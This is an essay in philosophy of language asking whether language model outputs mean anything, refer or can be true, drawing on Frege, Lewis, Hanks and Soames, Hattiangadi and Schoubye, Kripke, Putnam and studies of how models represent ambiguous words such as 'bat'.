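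Language models sometimes make up people and books. Suppose one writes "Oswin Tarrabee was born in Leeds", but there is no such person. Frege discusses a similar case, in which a man says "that lime tree" when he only seems to see one. The man has strayed into fiction without knowing or wanting it, and neither his sentence nor its negation is true. On this view, the sentence about Tarrabee would be neither true nor false. A fact-checker would probably prefer to mark it false, as Russell's analysis would allow. Still, Frege can agree that the model has gone wrong, and that "There is a scholar called Oswin Tarrabee" is false.

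### Expressing a thought without asserting it

"Is Madrid the capital of Spain?" expresses the same thought as "Madrid is the capital of Spain", but the declarative sentence normally also presents it as true. Frege therefore distinguishes thinking, which is grasping a thought, from judging, which is recognising that it is true, and asserting, which is making that judgement known. Scientists typically grasp a thought as a question and judge it true only after a long investigation.

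Philosophers now call this the distinction between content and force. Peter Geach, who credited the point to Frege, gave the best-known argument for it in the 1960s. Consider this inference:

1. If Madrid is the capital of Spain, the Spanish parliament meets in Madrid.
2. Madrid is the capital of Spain.
3. So the Spanish parliament meets in Madrid.

Someone who reasons this way asserts in line 2 that Madrid is the capital, but not in line 1, where the same words are only the "if" part. The inference is valid only if the words have the same content both times, so the assertion can't be part of the content.

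Adding the word "true" does not supply the missing force. An actor who says "It is true that the house is on fire" has asserted no more than one who says "The house is on fire". Actors' lines still express thoughts, but Frege compares assertions on a stage to stage thunder and stage fights, and remarks that actors don't lie even when they speak a line they are sure is false.

On this view, the model's sentence about Madrid may have the form of an assertion without the force of one, and still express a true thought. However, Munton (2017), discussing Frege's remarks about fiction, takes him to hold that in fiction, sentences which ordinarily have a *Bedeutung* lose it but still express a thought. Since a sentence's *Bedeutung* is its truth value, a model's sentence might lose its truth value too if nobody puts it forward seriously.

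The 1892 passage that Munton quotes does not obviously go so far. In it, Frege says that when an actor speaks the line "The thought that 5 is a prime number is true", the line contains only a thought, the same one as "5 is a prime number". By 1918 Frege insists that a true thought is true timelessly. Since 5 is prime, the natural conclusion is that the thought in the line is true, although the actor does not claim that it is. But Evnine, in *Frege on Truth, Beauty and Goodness*, quotes Frege's remark that logic's real concern lies in assertoric force and not in the word "true".

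### What makes the marks express the thought

The thought that Madrid is the capital of Spain is true whether a geographer writes the sentence, a model generates it or nobody produces it at all. If ants happened to trace the same sentence, the thought would still be true, but we would hesitate to call their track true. To call a particular occurrence of the sentence true, we need it to express the thought, and Frege never says in general what that takes. He had little reason to, because he was writing about people who already shared a language and he wanted to keep psychology out of logic.

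Frege's scattered remarks suggest different views. He says that the same wording can come to express a different thought because languages change, so the sense of a sentence seems to depend on the state of a shared language. In 1892 he had written that anyone who knows a language well enough grasps the senses of its proper names. *Demythologizing the Third Realm* (2015) argues that, on Frege's view, language also enables people to grasp thoughts. On this reading, a model's sentence could express a thought by belonging to the language.

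Another of his examples ties the sense of a name to the individual who uses it. Leo Peter knows Dr Gustav Lauben as the only doctor living in a certain house, while Herbert Garner knows only when and where Lauben was born. According to Frege, the two men do not speak the same language with respect to this name, and they connect different thoughts with "Dr Gustav Lauben has been wounded". On this account, it is hard to say which thought about Peano a model's sentence would express, because the model might have no way of knowing Peano, or its training text might supply thousands of ways.

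Frege softens the problem by adding that such thoughts always have the same truth value, since they are about the same man. So perhaps we could know that the sentence about Peano is false without knowing which thought it expresses. However, on the usual reading of Frege, a name refers to its bearer through its sense. If the model's "Peano" has no definite sense, Frege can't assume that it still refers to Peano. Philosophers who explain reference by a name's history can assume this more easily, because they don't require a name to have a sense.

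There are also two passages that bring in intentions. One is the remark that we would call no picture true unless someone meant it to show something. The other is his account of communication, in which one person changes something in the outer world, and the change is supposed to get another person to grasp a thought and take it to be true. That is not far from Grice. If such an intention were necessary for expressing a thought, a model's output would express one only if somebody had the intention. But Frege is describing how people pass thoughts to one another, and he does not say that marks without such an intention express nothing. (He does say that with words like "I" and "today" the wording alone is not enough, and the circumstances of speaking have to complete it.)

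Most of the modern dispute is about what it takes for a sentence to express a proposition. Two philosophers can agree that there are propositions, and that the one about Madrid is true, and still disagree about whether a model's sentence expresses it. One may think that expressing a proposition takes a speaker's intention, and the other that the rules of English or the history of the words are enough. Frege's theory is compatible with both views.

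### Languages and the populations that use them

David Lewis described the gap more exactly in "Languages and Language" (1975), though he was writing about people. He uses "a language" to mean a mathematical function that assigns meanings to strings of sounds or marks. Roughly, a sentence's meaning determines the possible situations in which it would be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lewis's Theory of Languages as Conventions* explains that such a function is an abstract object, which a community makes real by adopting it as a convention.

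English, in this sense, pairs "Madrid is the capital of Spain" with the proposition that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Another function, Swapped English, is exactly like English except that "Spain" and "Portugal" trade meanings. It pairs the same string with the proposition that Madrid is the capital of Portugal. Both functions exist, in whatever way mathematical objects do. The string is true in English and false in Swapped English, and the marks alone do not determine which function to interpret them by.

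People's behaviour favours English over Swapped English because they follow a convention for English that nobody follows for Swapped English. For Lewis, a convention is a regularity that people keep to because they expect others to, although a different regularity would have served as well. Driving on the right is an example. In a population that uses English, people try not to utter sentences that are false in English, and they tend to believe what they hear because they expect others to be doing the same. Lewis calls this a convention of truthfulness and trust, and thinks that people's interest in communicating keeps it going.

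Lewis also thought that a population could use a language even if its members had no grammar represented in their heads, a claim Chomsky would reject. If Lewis is right, a model could lack a human kind of grammar and still produce sentences of English.

Lewis defines what it is for a population to use a language, but he does not say how to treat a string that comes from outside the population. It is doubtful at best that a language model is a member. To be truthful in Lewis's sense, a speaker must try to say only what is true, and conventions depend on people's preferences and their beliefs about one another. If models have no beliefs or preferences, they can't take part in the convention. Their readers can still do the half that requires trust, and they often believe a model's output because they take it to be English.

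Lewis's description of language gives some support to a strict answer. He describes it as a human activity in which people utter sounds or inscribe marks, and others respond to those they "observe to have been so produced". Taken literally, this covers only sounds and marks made by people, so it excludes a model's text as well as the ants' track.

However, a sentence can have a meaning in a population's language even if nobody in the population has used it. Nobody has uttered most English sentences. John Hawthorne argued in 1990 that the convention doesn't cover all of them, because listeners would not trust a speaker who produced an enormously long one, suspecting that the speaker had lost track. Lewis answered in 1992 that use settles the meanings of the sentences people do use, and that the natural rules for those sentences extend to the rest. A new English sentence written by a model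 will therefore have a meaning in English.

This reply is about sentence types, however, and the ants can trace an English sentence type as well as a model can. We need a reason to evaluate a particular occurrence as English and not as Swapped English or as nothing at all. Suppose a departure board automatically assembles "The 10.15 to Leeds is on time" from a database. Nobody uttered the sentence, and the board does not belong to any population of speakers, but passengers still take the sentence to be English and will call it false if the train is late. The board is connected with English speakers because a railway company set it up to inform them. A language model is also connected with English speakers, since their writing shaped it and they rely on what it produces, but the ants' track has no such connection. Lewis's theory leaves open which connections are enough, and whether conventions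 can give meaning to text from a machine that does not take part in them is still disputed.

### Propositions as things that people do

Frege and Lewis both begin with abstract objects that have truth conditions independently of people, who then grasp the thoughts (Frege) or adopt the languages (Lewis). Kamangar (2021) describes this Platonist reading of Frege, on which thoughts explain people's grasping and judging, as the dominant one. The philosophers Peter Hanks and Scott Soames reverse this order and explain representation by starting with people. They find it mysterious that an abstract object in a third realm could represent Madrid as being any way at all, but quite ordinary that a person could.

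Soames developed the alternative in *What Is Meaning?* (2010), and Hanks in *Propositional Content* (2015). When people think that Madrid is the capital of Spain, they predicate of Madrid the property of being Spain's capital. Each such act is a particular event in someone's life, and the proposition is the type that all these acts share. Hanks likens predicating to sorting. A person who puts a green marble in the pile for blue ones has made a mistake, and so has a person who mentally sorts Barcelona with the national capitals. The type is true or false because the particular acts are.

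Hanks and Soames disagree about force. Soames holds that predicating is neutral: someone who merely imagines that Barcelona is the capital predicates that property of Barcelona without endorsing anything, and judging adds the endorsement. This keeps Frege's distinction between content and force. Hanks rejects the distinction and holds that to predicate is already to commit oneself, while asking and ordering are acts of other kinds. He then has to explain why an actor, or someone using an "if" clause, is not committed to what they say, and he answers that the context cancels the commitment. It is not clear that this works. If the commitment is part of what makes the act what it is, cancelling it may produce a different act, and then the inference about the Spanish parliament no longer has the same content in both premises.

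Now suppose a model prints

4,827,193 × 9,163,058 = 44,231,849,436,194

and nobody has ever considered this multiplication. The equation is correct. But if truth comes from acts of predicating, and nobody has performed this one, it is unclear where its truth comes from. The orders of a pack of cards raise the same difficulty.

Defenders of the theory can reply that the type exists without any instance. A sequence of chess moves that nobody has played may still end in checkmate. Similarly, nobody has predicated this product of these numbers, but anyone who did so would be right, and that is enough for the type to be true. The reply is reasonable, but it concedes something to Frege, because a type that exists and is true without anybody's performing it looks much like a thought in his third realm. The theory still differs from Frege's in its explanation, which now appeals to acts that people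 could perform.

The sentence about Madrid is easier, because many people have performed the act it expresses. The proposition is true even if the model predicates nothing, but in that case the model's sentence could be true only indirectly, because it expresses the type of act that English speakers perform with those words. On Hanks's theory, a person who states that Madrid is the capital performs an act that is itself true.

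The equation was correct when the model printed it, before any reader understood or accepted it. This gives act theorists a good reason to rely on the type of act, and not on a reader to perform the missing act. On Soames's theory, readers perform it as soon as they understand the sentence. On Hanks's theory, readers who understand the multiplication but suspend judgement have not straightforwardly performed it, because they have not committed themselves. Act theorists who rely on the type still face the question that Frege left open, because the existence of the type does not explain why this string of digits expresses it.

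## Without a speaker's intentions the output means nothing

Even if a true proposition exists whether or not anyone expresses it, something has to connect a particular string of marks to it. Several writers hold that only an intention can do this. The literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels defended an extreme version of this view in their 1982 essay on literary interpretation, "Against Theory". They imagined someone on a beach who finds the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal" in the sand. Then a wave washes up and leaves the second stanza.

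For Knapp and Michaels, the walker has only two possible explanations: an agent capable of intentions wrote the stanzas, perhaps the living sea or Wordsworth's ghost, or a mechanical process such as erosion produced them. If the process was mechanical, they argue, the marks only resemble words. *Against Theory, now with bots!* (Siraganian, 2021) quotes the passage in which Knapp and Michaels apply this argument to machines. They thought that whether computers can speak depends on whether computers are capable of intentions, because "there is no such thing as intentionless language".

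The critic Toril Moi objects that the walker immediately recognises the marks as words, and would have to make herself forget what they mean to see them as anything less than words. Siraganian replies that anyone who reads the marks has already decided to see them as intended. But passengers read an automatic departure board without supposing that anybody composed its sentences.

The choice between an agent and an accident also fits language models badly. A model's writing English is not a coincidence, as waves writing Wordsworth would be. Knapp and Michaels could still deny that the output has a meaning, but they would need a reason other than its being accidental. Bewes, in *What if?*, a reply to a later essay by Michaels, raises the further difficulty that their notion of intention can become very broad. One sympathetic critic counts the purposiveness of a literary work itself as intention,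 without requiring any event in the artist's mind. If intention is understood this broadly, it is no longer obvious that a model's output lacks it.

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on the form of language, such as a language model, cannot learn meaning, which they take to be a relation between expressions and communicative intentions. They imagine two English speakers on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it is good at finding patterns, and eventually it can predict how one islander will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and sends the answers itself. This works for small talk, but when one islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus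 cannot help, because it has no idea what the words "bear" and "stick" refer to.

They tried a similar plea for help on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and got useless replies. Current models give sensible advice about bears, and many process images as well as text, so the story no longer describes what models can do. This doesn't show that their advice refers to bears, and a later version of the argument that it doesn't refer to them does not depend on models giving bad answers.

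### Sita and the bat

The philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give the fullest statement of the argument. It has two premises:

1. An expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if its producer has suitable communicative intentions and other attitudes, such as beliefs about what the expression means.
2. Language models do not have such attitudes.

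It follows that a model's outputs mean nothing. Unlike Bender and Koller, they do not base the first premise on the claim that speakers need contact with what they talk about. They accept that someone today can refer to Aristotle without having had contact with him.

Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window". English has two nouns spelled "bat", so she could be talking about a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that her intention decides which. In their best example, Sita believes that the thing in the window is an animal, but it is really a piece of sports equipment. Everyone else can see this and naturally takes her to be talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is nevertheless false. If that is right, her intention determined what she said, even though her listeners had every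 reason to interpret her differently.

In Kripke's case of the man raking leaves, by contrast, having Smith in mind did not make the name "Jones" refer to Smith. The two verdicts are compatible because Sita's intention selects one of the meanings that "bat" already has in English, whereas "Jones" is not one of Smith's names in the speakers' language.

Whether "Malik is quite tall" is true depends on whom he is being compared with. Malik is five years old and 130 cm tall, which is tall for his age but short for a human being. If Sita says the sentence and is comparing him with other five-year-olds, her remark is true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that her intention determines the comparison, and they say the same of pronouns such as "she". They set aside cases in which a model takes the comparison from a user's prompt. That exception could cover much of what models write, because they usually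 write in response to a prompt. For example, a user who asks whether Malik is tall for his age has supplied the comparison.

### From ambiguous words to all words

These examples concern sentences that people can use to say different things on different occasions. To conclude that all model output is meaningless, Hattiangadi and Schoubye need to extend the point to every expression. Like Lewis, they start from the fact that the same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and that a community's conventions favour one of them. These conventions change, as they did for the word "awful". People can communicate only if they converge on an interpretation, so something has to determine which conventions apply each time.

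They illustrate this last step with the sentence "There is something in the boot". In Canadian English a boot is footwear, while in British English it can also be the luggage space of a car. They say Sita's intention determines which variety of English she is speaking. But they add that among Canadians in Toronto, she cannot use the sentence to say something about a car, because she has no reason to expect her listeners to understand it that way.

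The Toronto case weakens the general argument. If the context rules out one of the two meanings, it is unclear why an intention is still needed to select the other. Similarly, "Hydrogen is lighter than oxygen" has only one meaning for a reader of English, so there is no ambiguity for an intention to resolve.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that there is always a tie, because in some possible language "hydrogen" refers to lead. Something must therefore connect this occurrence of the word with English. That is right, as the ants' track illustrates, but the connection need not be an intention. It could also be the word's history, or the setting in which people use and rely on the text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to rule these out separately. Against the appeal to history, they cite Kripke's requirement that people who pick up a name intend to keep its reference.

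English presumably has its conventions because many people have had intentions, but it doesn't follow that each use of an English word needs its own intention. Suppose Luke's phone changes "bear" to "beer", so his friend reads "There's a beer in the garden". Nobody intended to write "beer", yet the message means that there is a beer in the garden, which is why Luke has to send a correction. Luke did intend to send a message in English, so the example still involves a speaker's intentions, but it suggests that there need not be one behind every word.

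An ambiguous word can lack a definite meaning without being meaningless. If a model describes a photograph of an empty window with "A bat is stuck in the window", perhaps nothing determines which kind of bat the sentence is about. But the sentence is false on both readings, and that is a good reason to call it false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye move directly from the claim that no fact determines which meaning an output has to the claim that the output is meaningless.

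The word "and" is a hard case for them, since it isn't ambiguous in this way and doesn't name anything. On one theory, its meaning consists in the inferences people make with it, such as inferring "Madrid is a capital" from "Madrid is a capital and Leeds is not". A model can follow that pattern. They reply that an AND-gate, an electronic circuit, has the same structure, although its 1s and 0s may stand for "bright" and "dim" or for high and low voltage. Following the pattern amounts to meaning "and" only if the parts joined by the word express propositions. That seems correct, but whether a model's sentences express propositions is what the argument was supposed to settle.

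### Intentions without a conscious plan

Speakers rarely think about conventions while they talk, and small children speak well without having the concept of a convention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore require only implicit attitudes. An explicit belief consists of concepts, and the person who holds it can put it into words. An implicit belief is information stored in the way a system is organised, and it shows in the system's behaviour. Suppose Sita has two concepts that correspond to "bat", one of mammals and one of sports equipment. If a belief containing the mammal concept leads her to say "A bat is stuck in the window", then she implicitly intends to say that a mammal is stuck there, without any further mental act.

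This requirement is modest, and it makes the second premise a claim about what happens inside a model. They give several reasons to think that models don't meet it.

One argument is that models process tokens, which often aren't units of meaning. A common method builds the list of tokens by merging characters that frequently occur together, so English text is likely to yield "ee" and "ea" but not "aa". On this argument, information about which units are meaningful is lost. But software can convert tokens back into exactly the original text, so the information is still there, even if the tokens don't mark it. Speech also lacks reliable pauses between words, yet children learn to pick the words out.

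They also point out that the same kind of network can process images, brain scans or proteins, and they doubt that a model can encode the fact that its data are language. But nerve cells also carry signals from the eyes and ears in much the same form, so the fact that a kind of network can process many types of data doesn't settle what a particular trained system represents.

Their next reason is that models are trained to predict tokens. They argue that any implicit beliefs a model has are therefore about statistical patterns, and any implicit intention is an intention to predict. They contrast this with Sita, who is asked how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She understands the names, remembers that the F train from Roosevelt Avenue stops near the university, and wants to answer sincerely. They say that a model has no memories of these places to consult. This may be true,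 but it doesn't follow from the training. Prediction is only the first phase of training, and even a system that learns only to predict text about New York may learn something about New York, just as a student who studies only to pass an examination may learn chemistry in the process.

Random sampling gives them a better argument. Developers usually set a model's "temperature", which controls how often it picks less likely tokens, above zero. Sita could word her directions in several ways, but all of them would express the same proposition. A model's random choice of tokens can change its answer as well as the wording. When it answers the same question inconsistently, it is hard to say which answer it meant. The argument is much weaker if the model recommends the F train every time and only the wording varies. Developers can also set the temperature to zero, and it would be strange if changing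 that setting were enough to remove an obstacle to meaning.

### Whether "bat" has one vector or many

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's most specific claim is about ambiguous words. A model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and they write that "bat" gets the same vector whether it refers to a mammal or to sports equipment. So even if an internal state involving that vector caused a model to output "bat", the state could not determine which kind of bat the word was about.

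This is correct about the input. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, explain that a model starts by assigning the same vector to every occurrence of a word, apart from any adjustment for its position. The model then passes the vectors through layers, which are successive stages of calculation, and each layer changes a word's vector based on the surrounding text. If two occurrences of "bat" have different vectors in a later layer, the difference must come from their contexts.

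Researchers have known for years that such differences carry information about meaning. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019), Andy Coenen and colleagues studied BERT, Google's 2018 language model. When they plotted its vectors for "die", the verb and the singular of "dice" fell into separate clusters. They also used hand-labelled text to average the vectors for each sense of a word, then assigned each new occurrence to the sense with the nearest average. This simple method scored about 71 out of 100 on a standard test, compared with about 65 for always choosing the most common sense.

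Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, tracked ambiguous words through every layer of three models that, unlike BERT, generate text from left to right. The largest, Qwen2.5-32B, has about 270 times as many parameters as the smallest, GPT-2 Small. Each test used a pair of sentences that shared a word, such as one about the bank of a river and one about depositing money at a bank. Depending on the model, there were 156 to 167 pairs for words with unrelated meanings and 86 to 94 for words whose meanings have drifted apart, such as "mouse". They measured the distance between the shared word's two vectors on a scale where 0 means the vectors point in the same direction and 1 means they are at right angles. For unrelated meanings in Qwen, the median distance was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in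 the middle layers and 0.42 in the late layers. The distance also rose and then fell in the other two models.

They then took the vector from one sentence, put it in the corresponding place in the other, and looked at the ten tokens the model ranked most likely to come next. In Qwen, the share of these tokens that matched the predictions for the sentence the vector came from was about 24% in the early layers, 66–69% in the middle layers, and 95% in the late layers. The high match in the late layers is expected, since a model computes its prediction directly from the final vector. The match in the middle layers is more informative because it shows that the differences between the vectors affect what the model goes on to write.

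The study is weaker evidence that the vectors differ because of sense. Scott and colleagues kept only pairs for which the model already made different predictions. Because the models process text from left to right, the word "river" in "The bank of the river was muddy" cannot affect the vector for "bank", so some of the distance must come from other differences between the sentences. As a control, they compared the vectors for a word such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The median distance in the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, the third model, was 0.22 for these and 0.55 for words with two unrelated meanings, so word order cannot be the whole explanation. A better control would have compared the vectors for "bank" in two unrelated sentences where it has the same sense.

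The vectors also don't fall neatly into dictionary senses. Marques and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Mosolova and others in which no method of grouping vectors without labelled examples did better than putting all of a word's occurrences in one group.

Evidence from behaviour is stronger. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) asked 57 models to choose the sense of a word in a sentence from the list in WordNet, a large lexical database. The best model chose correctly 95.6% of the time. In an earlier study of 400 items, GPT-4o scored 82.5 and a human expert 91.25, though with an older answer key. For the new key, several models picked out suspicious items and three lexicographers reviewed them, which led to 211 changed labels and 56 deleted items. This check would have missed mistakes in the old key that the models shared. The lexicographers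 often disagreed with one another on the hard items, scoring 0.537 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When Philippov and colleagues merged WordNet's fine distinctions into broader ones, comparable to the difference between the two kinds of bat, a top model was statistically equivalent to the experts on three of four lists of senses.

The word "bat" has one input vector but many later ones, so the single input vector doesn't prevent models from distinguishing its senses. Models are very good at telling from context which sense a word has, but the tests that show this used words already in the text or senses that the researchers supplied. An implicit intention would have to be at work before the model wrote "bat", and showing that would take a different experiment.

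The evidence also does not answer a more general objection. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that any set of vectors has many possible interpretations, and that a community with the same texts but wildly different meanings would have produced the same model. A model can distinguish the "bat" that occurs near "cave" from the "bat" that occurs near "wicket" without referring to either thing. However, a pattern of activity in Sita's brain also has many possible interpretations when considered in isolation, yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye take it for granted that her concept refers to mammals. Something more than having a separate concept for each sense must make that true, and the dispute is then about whether models have it too.

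### Learning from text that means nothing

People learn a lot from models' output, which is puzzling if the output means nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that readers give the output an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent user of English produced it. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it outputs "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly". They hold that there is no fact about what "bat" means here, but that readers take it to mean the animal because only that reading answers the question and because it is more likely to teach them something.

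They have used the method themselves. When discussing Malik, they cite ChatGPT for the average height of five-year-old boys, 102–109 cm. On their view, ChatGPT's output did not mean this, and they learned it by pretending that it did.

The account has to explain mistakes as well as successes. If readers chose the most useful interpretation, many errors would disappear. For example, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" would be true, and so more useful, if "Peano" referred to Gödel. The pretence rules out this interpretation because a competent user of English does not call Gödel "Peano". Within the pretence, the sentence about Peano is false and the sentence about flying mammals is true, so a fact-checker can tell them apart.

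Ambiguous output is harder to check. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a cricket bat stuck in a window and asks what is there, and the model answers "A bat". A charitable reader will count the answer as correct. If the model then writes "It probably flew in at dusk", the first answer looks like a mistake. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that the reader should now pretend something different, but they can't say that the reader has discovered what the model meant.

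A more serious problem is that the ants' track has an ersatz meaning too. If ants happened to trace "A bat is a mammal", a reader could pretend that an English speaker had written it, but the pretence would give them no reason to believe it. People often have good reason to believe what a model writes. Hattiangadi and Schoubye acknowledge that meaningless output cannot be testimony, and leave open how people gain knowledge from it. The pretence is the same in both cases, so it can't explain why the model's output is more credible. The explanation must lie in how the text was produced. The people who rank a model's answers during training read them as English, so the training favours answers that are correct on that reading. The English interpretation therefore helps to shape the output before any user starts pretending, which is a reason to treat it as the right one over the countless others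 that the same marks could have.

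## Words keep their reference through their history of use

A model writes English because it learned from text that English speakers wrote. Some philosophers think this history can make the model's words refer, whether or not the model intends anything. They start from externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the user's mind, such as where the word came from.

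The best-known version of this view comes from Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures from 1970 that became a book in 1980. Parents name a baby and talk about the child to their friends, who talk to other people, and the name passes from speaker to speaker in a chain. Someone who once heard about Richard Feynman in a marketplace may know only that he is a famous physicist. That person can still refer to Feynman, because the chain of communication that reached them started with him. Kripke was attacking an older theory, which held that a name refers to whoever fits the description the speaker associates with it. "A famous physicist" also fits Murray Gell-Mann, so the description doesn't single out Feynman.

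Hilary Putnam argued similarly about words for kinds of things. Twin Earth is an imaginary planet like ours, except that the liquid in its rivers and lakes is XYZ, a compound different from H2O. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people had used it for. Putnam also pointed out that many speakers can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the remark is false, so "beech" must refer to beeches even when that speaker uses it.

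### One false belief is enough

Mandelkern and Linzen apply these arguments to Luke, the logic student whose text message credits Peano with Gödel's proof. They suppose that Luke first heard of Peano in an article that consisted of one sentence, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is therefore false, though it would be true of Gödel. If names referred to whoever fits the user's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true. But the message is false, so names don't refer in this way.

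Luke could refer to Peano even if he were wrong to infer that people in Peano's day called him "Peano". Both men might, for example, have gone by "Georg Kreisel" during their lives and received their present names from later writers.

Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that Luke refers to Peano because reading the article made him part of a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. The ants are not part of that community. Suppose developers train a model on the same article and it outputs the same false claim. Like Luke, the model has never met Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel. Sceptics object that a model receives only strings of symbols, and that the shape of a string doesn't determine what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen agree that shape doesn't determine reference, but people used these strings to talk about Peano, and the strings have that history whether or not the model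 has access to it. Luke himself is wrong about the history of his word, since he thinks it leads back to the person who proved incompleteness.

The important question is then whether a model belongs to the community, which they leave open. In favour of membership, they note that chatbots use language in ordinary ways when they interact. Membership might also require making the usual inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree", but models are best placed to learn such connections between words. They also accept that a model may belong to many communities at once because its training text is so varied. Some of its words could then lack a definite reference, as "football" might when nothing indicates whether the text is British or American.

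Their last example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, where his only contact with the world is through a screen that displays text and turns his brainwaves into messages. He gradually learns to write things like "Get me out of here!", and most people would presumably accept that he can also write about Peano. The example is good evidence that reference doesn't require seeing or touching things, but weaker evidence about models, because Izzy is human and readers will assume that he wants to get out.

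Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), gives a parallel argument but goes on to conclude that the names in a model's output do refer. Koch's example is Martha, who has been living with an isolated people in the South Pacific and first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist, who tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. Martha can then ask whether this is true, or whether Obama is still alive, and her questions will be about Obama. Koch assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states, so whatever connects the names in their output to people can't be an intention.

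### The aardvark named Napoleon

Kripke added a condition that makes this difficult. He thought that people who receive a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. If Kripke hears "Napoleon" and decides to give his pet aardvark that name, he doesn't meet the condition, and he can use the name for the aardvark.

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that any such intention must be very undemanding. It can't be an intention to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs, since that would make Luke's "Peano" refer to Gödel. It doesn't have to be conscious either. At most, a speaker needs an implicit intention to use the word in line with its history in the community. They call this intention "lightweight", though not trivial. Luke has it and the ants don't, but whether models have it is a hard question that would take a lot of philosophy of mind to resolve. So if Kripke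 was right that speakers need such an intention, their argument lowers the standard a model has to meet but doesn't show that any model meets it.

Koch tries to do without the intention by separating learning a name from using it later. People mostly use familiar names automatically, so for later uses Koch requires only that the speaker not intend to use the name differently. A model without intentions easily meets this requirement. When a speaker first learns a name, however, something has to ensure that their later use will continue the use they learned. An intention does this in people, and Koch argues that the design does it in models, because developers build them to apply words just as the training texts do. Kripke required the intention to exclude cases like the aardvark, and Koch thinks such cases can't arise in a system that never decides to rename anything.

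That last claim is too strong. If a user asks for help naming a pet aardvark, a model may suggest "Napoleon" and then add that Napoleon will need plenty of termites. This isn't a remark about the emperor. Koch could answer that the user's request started a new chain, and that a model keeps using a name as people have used it unless something in the conversation interferes. This view is more plausible and still doesn't require the model to intend anything.

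Cappelen and Deutsch, in *Reference Without Deference* (2024), deny that even people need the intention that Kripke required. They imagine Alfred, an anarchist who has read Kripke and trained himself never to intend to use a name as others do. A neighbour tells him that the noise at night comes from a newborn called Alpha. When Alfred says "I wish Alpha wouldn't scream so much", he is obviously talking about the baby. They also imagine a character, loosely modelled on Chomsky, who thinks the idea of reference is incoherent and never intends to preserve a word's reference, but whose words refer as well as anyone's. These examples resemble Kripke's own, since Alfred can refer to Alpha without the required intention just as Luke can refer to Peano without a true belief about him.

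Cappelen and Deutsch argue that the aardvark example doesn't support the condition. It shows at most that an intention to rename something can break a chain, not that a chain needs a further intention to keep it going. They are right, but their examples are better evidence about people than about models. Alfred lacks one special intention but has plenty of ordinary ones, such as the intention to complain about the child next door. Perhaps these ordinary intentions tie his "Alpha" to Alpha, and a model might have nothing like them.

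Suppose a parrot in a mathematics department has learned to squawk "Peano". The sound has a history that leads back to Peano, but it is doubtful that the squawk refers to him. If it doesn't, a causal chain is not enough for reference. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises a similar worry, that the appeal to natural history may make reference look "too thin". But besides lacking intentions, the parrot can't put the name into new sentences, replace it with "he" or answer a question about Peano, and a language model can do all of these. So the example doesn't show whether the squawk fails to refer because the parrot lacks intentions or because it lacks a command of how names work in a language.

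### Water and oxygen

In *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), a reply to Mandelkern and Linzen, Ostertag argues against the idea that a word's history is enough to give it a reference. He relies on the philosopher Peter Lipton's view that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we need to cite a difference between the two cases. Suppose John has paresis, a complication that arises only from untreated syphilis, and José and Maryan do not. If John is the only one of the three who had syphilis, that explains why he got paresis and they didn't, even though most people with untreated syphilis never get it.

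The history of the word "water" explains why the word, as people on Earth use it, refers to H2O and not to XYZ, since H2O is part of that history and XYZ isn't. But the history doesn't explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen. Every molecule of H2O contains an oxygen atom, so whenever people were in contact with H2O they were also in contact with oxygen, and oxygen is as much a part of the word's history as H2O is.

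Ostertag considers several repairs to the simple theory. Appealing to the occasion when people first named water doesn't help, because oxygen was present then too. Nor does it help to suppose that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, because chemists don't use "water" only in the presence of pure H2O. They also ask for a glass of water, which is never pure. If speakers defer only to what chemists say in scientific exchanges, we need to explain how speakers single out those exchanges, and the simple theory was supposed to avoid appealing to what speakers believe or can distinguish. Even in the laboratory, what chemists mean by "water" varies, because the exact mix of isotopes might matter in a sensitive experiment but doesn't matter for a warm water bath.

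Ostertag's example is a word that people use, so the argument isn't specific to models. If it works, history alone doesn't explain what anyone's words refer to. This is an old difficulty, which philosophers call the "qua problem". It affects names as well. When parents name a baby, the baby's nose is also present, so something has to explain why the name refers to the baby and not the nose.

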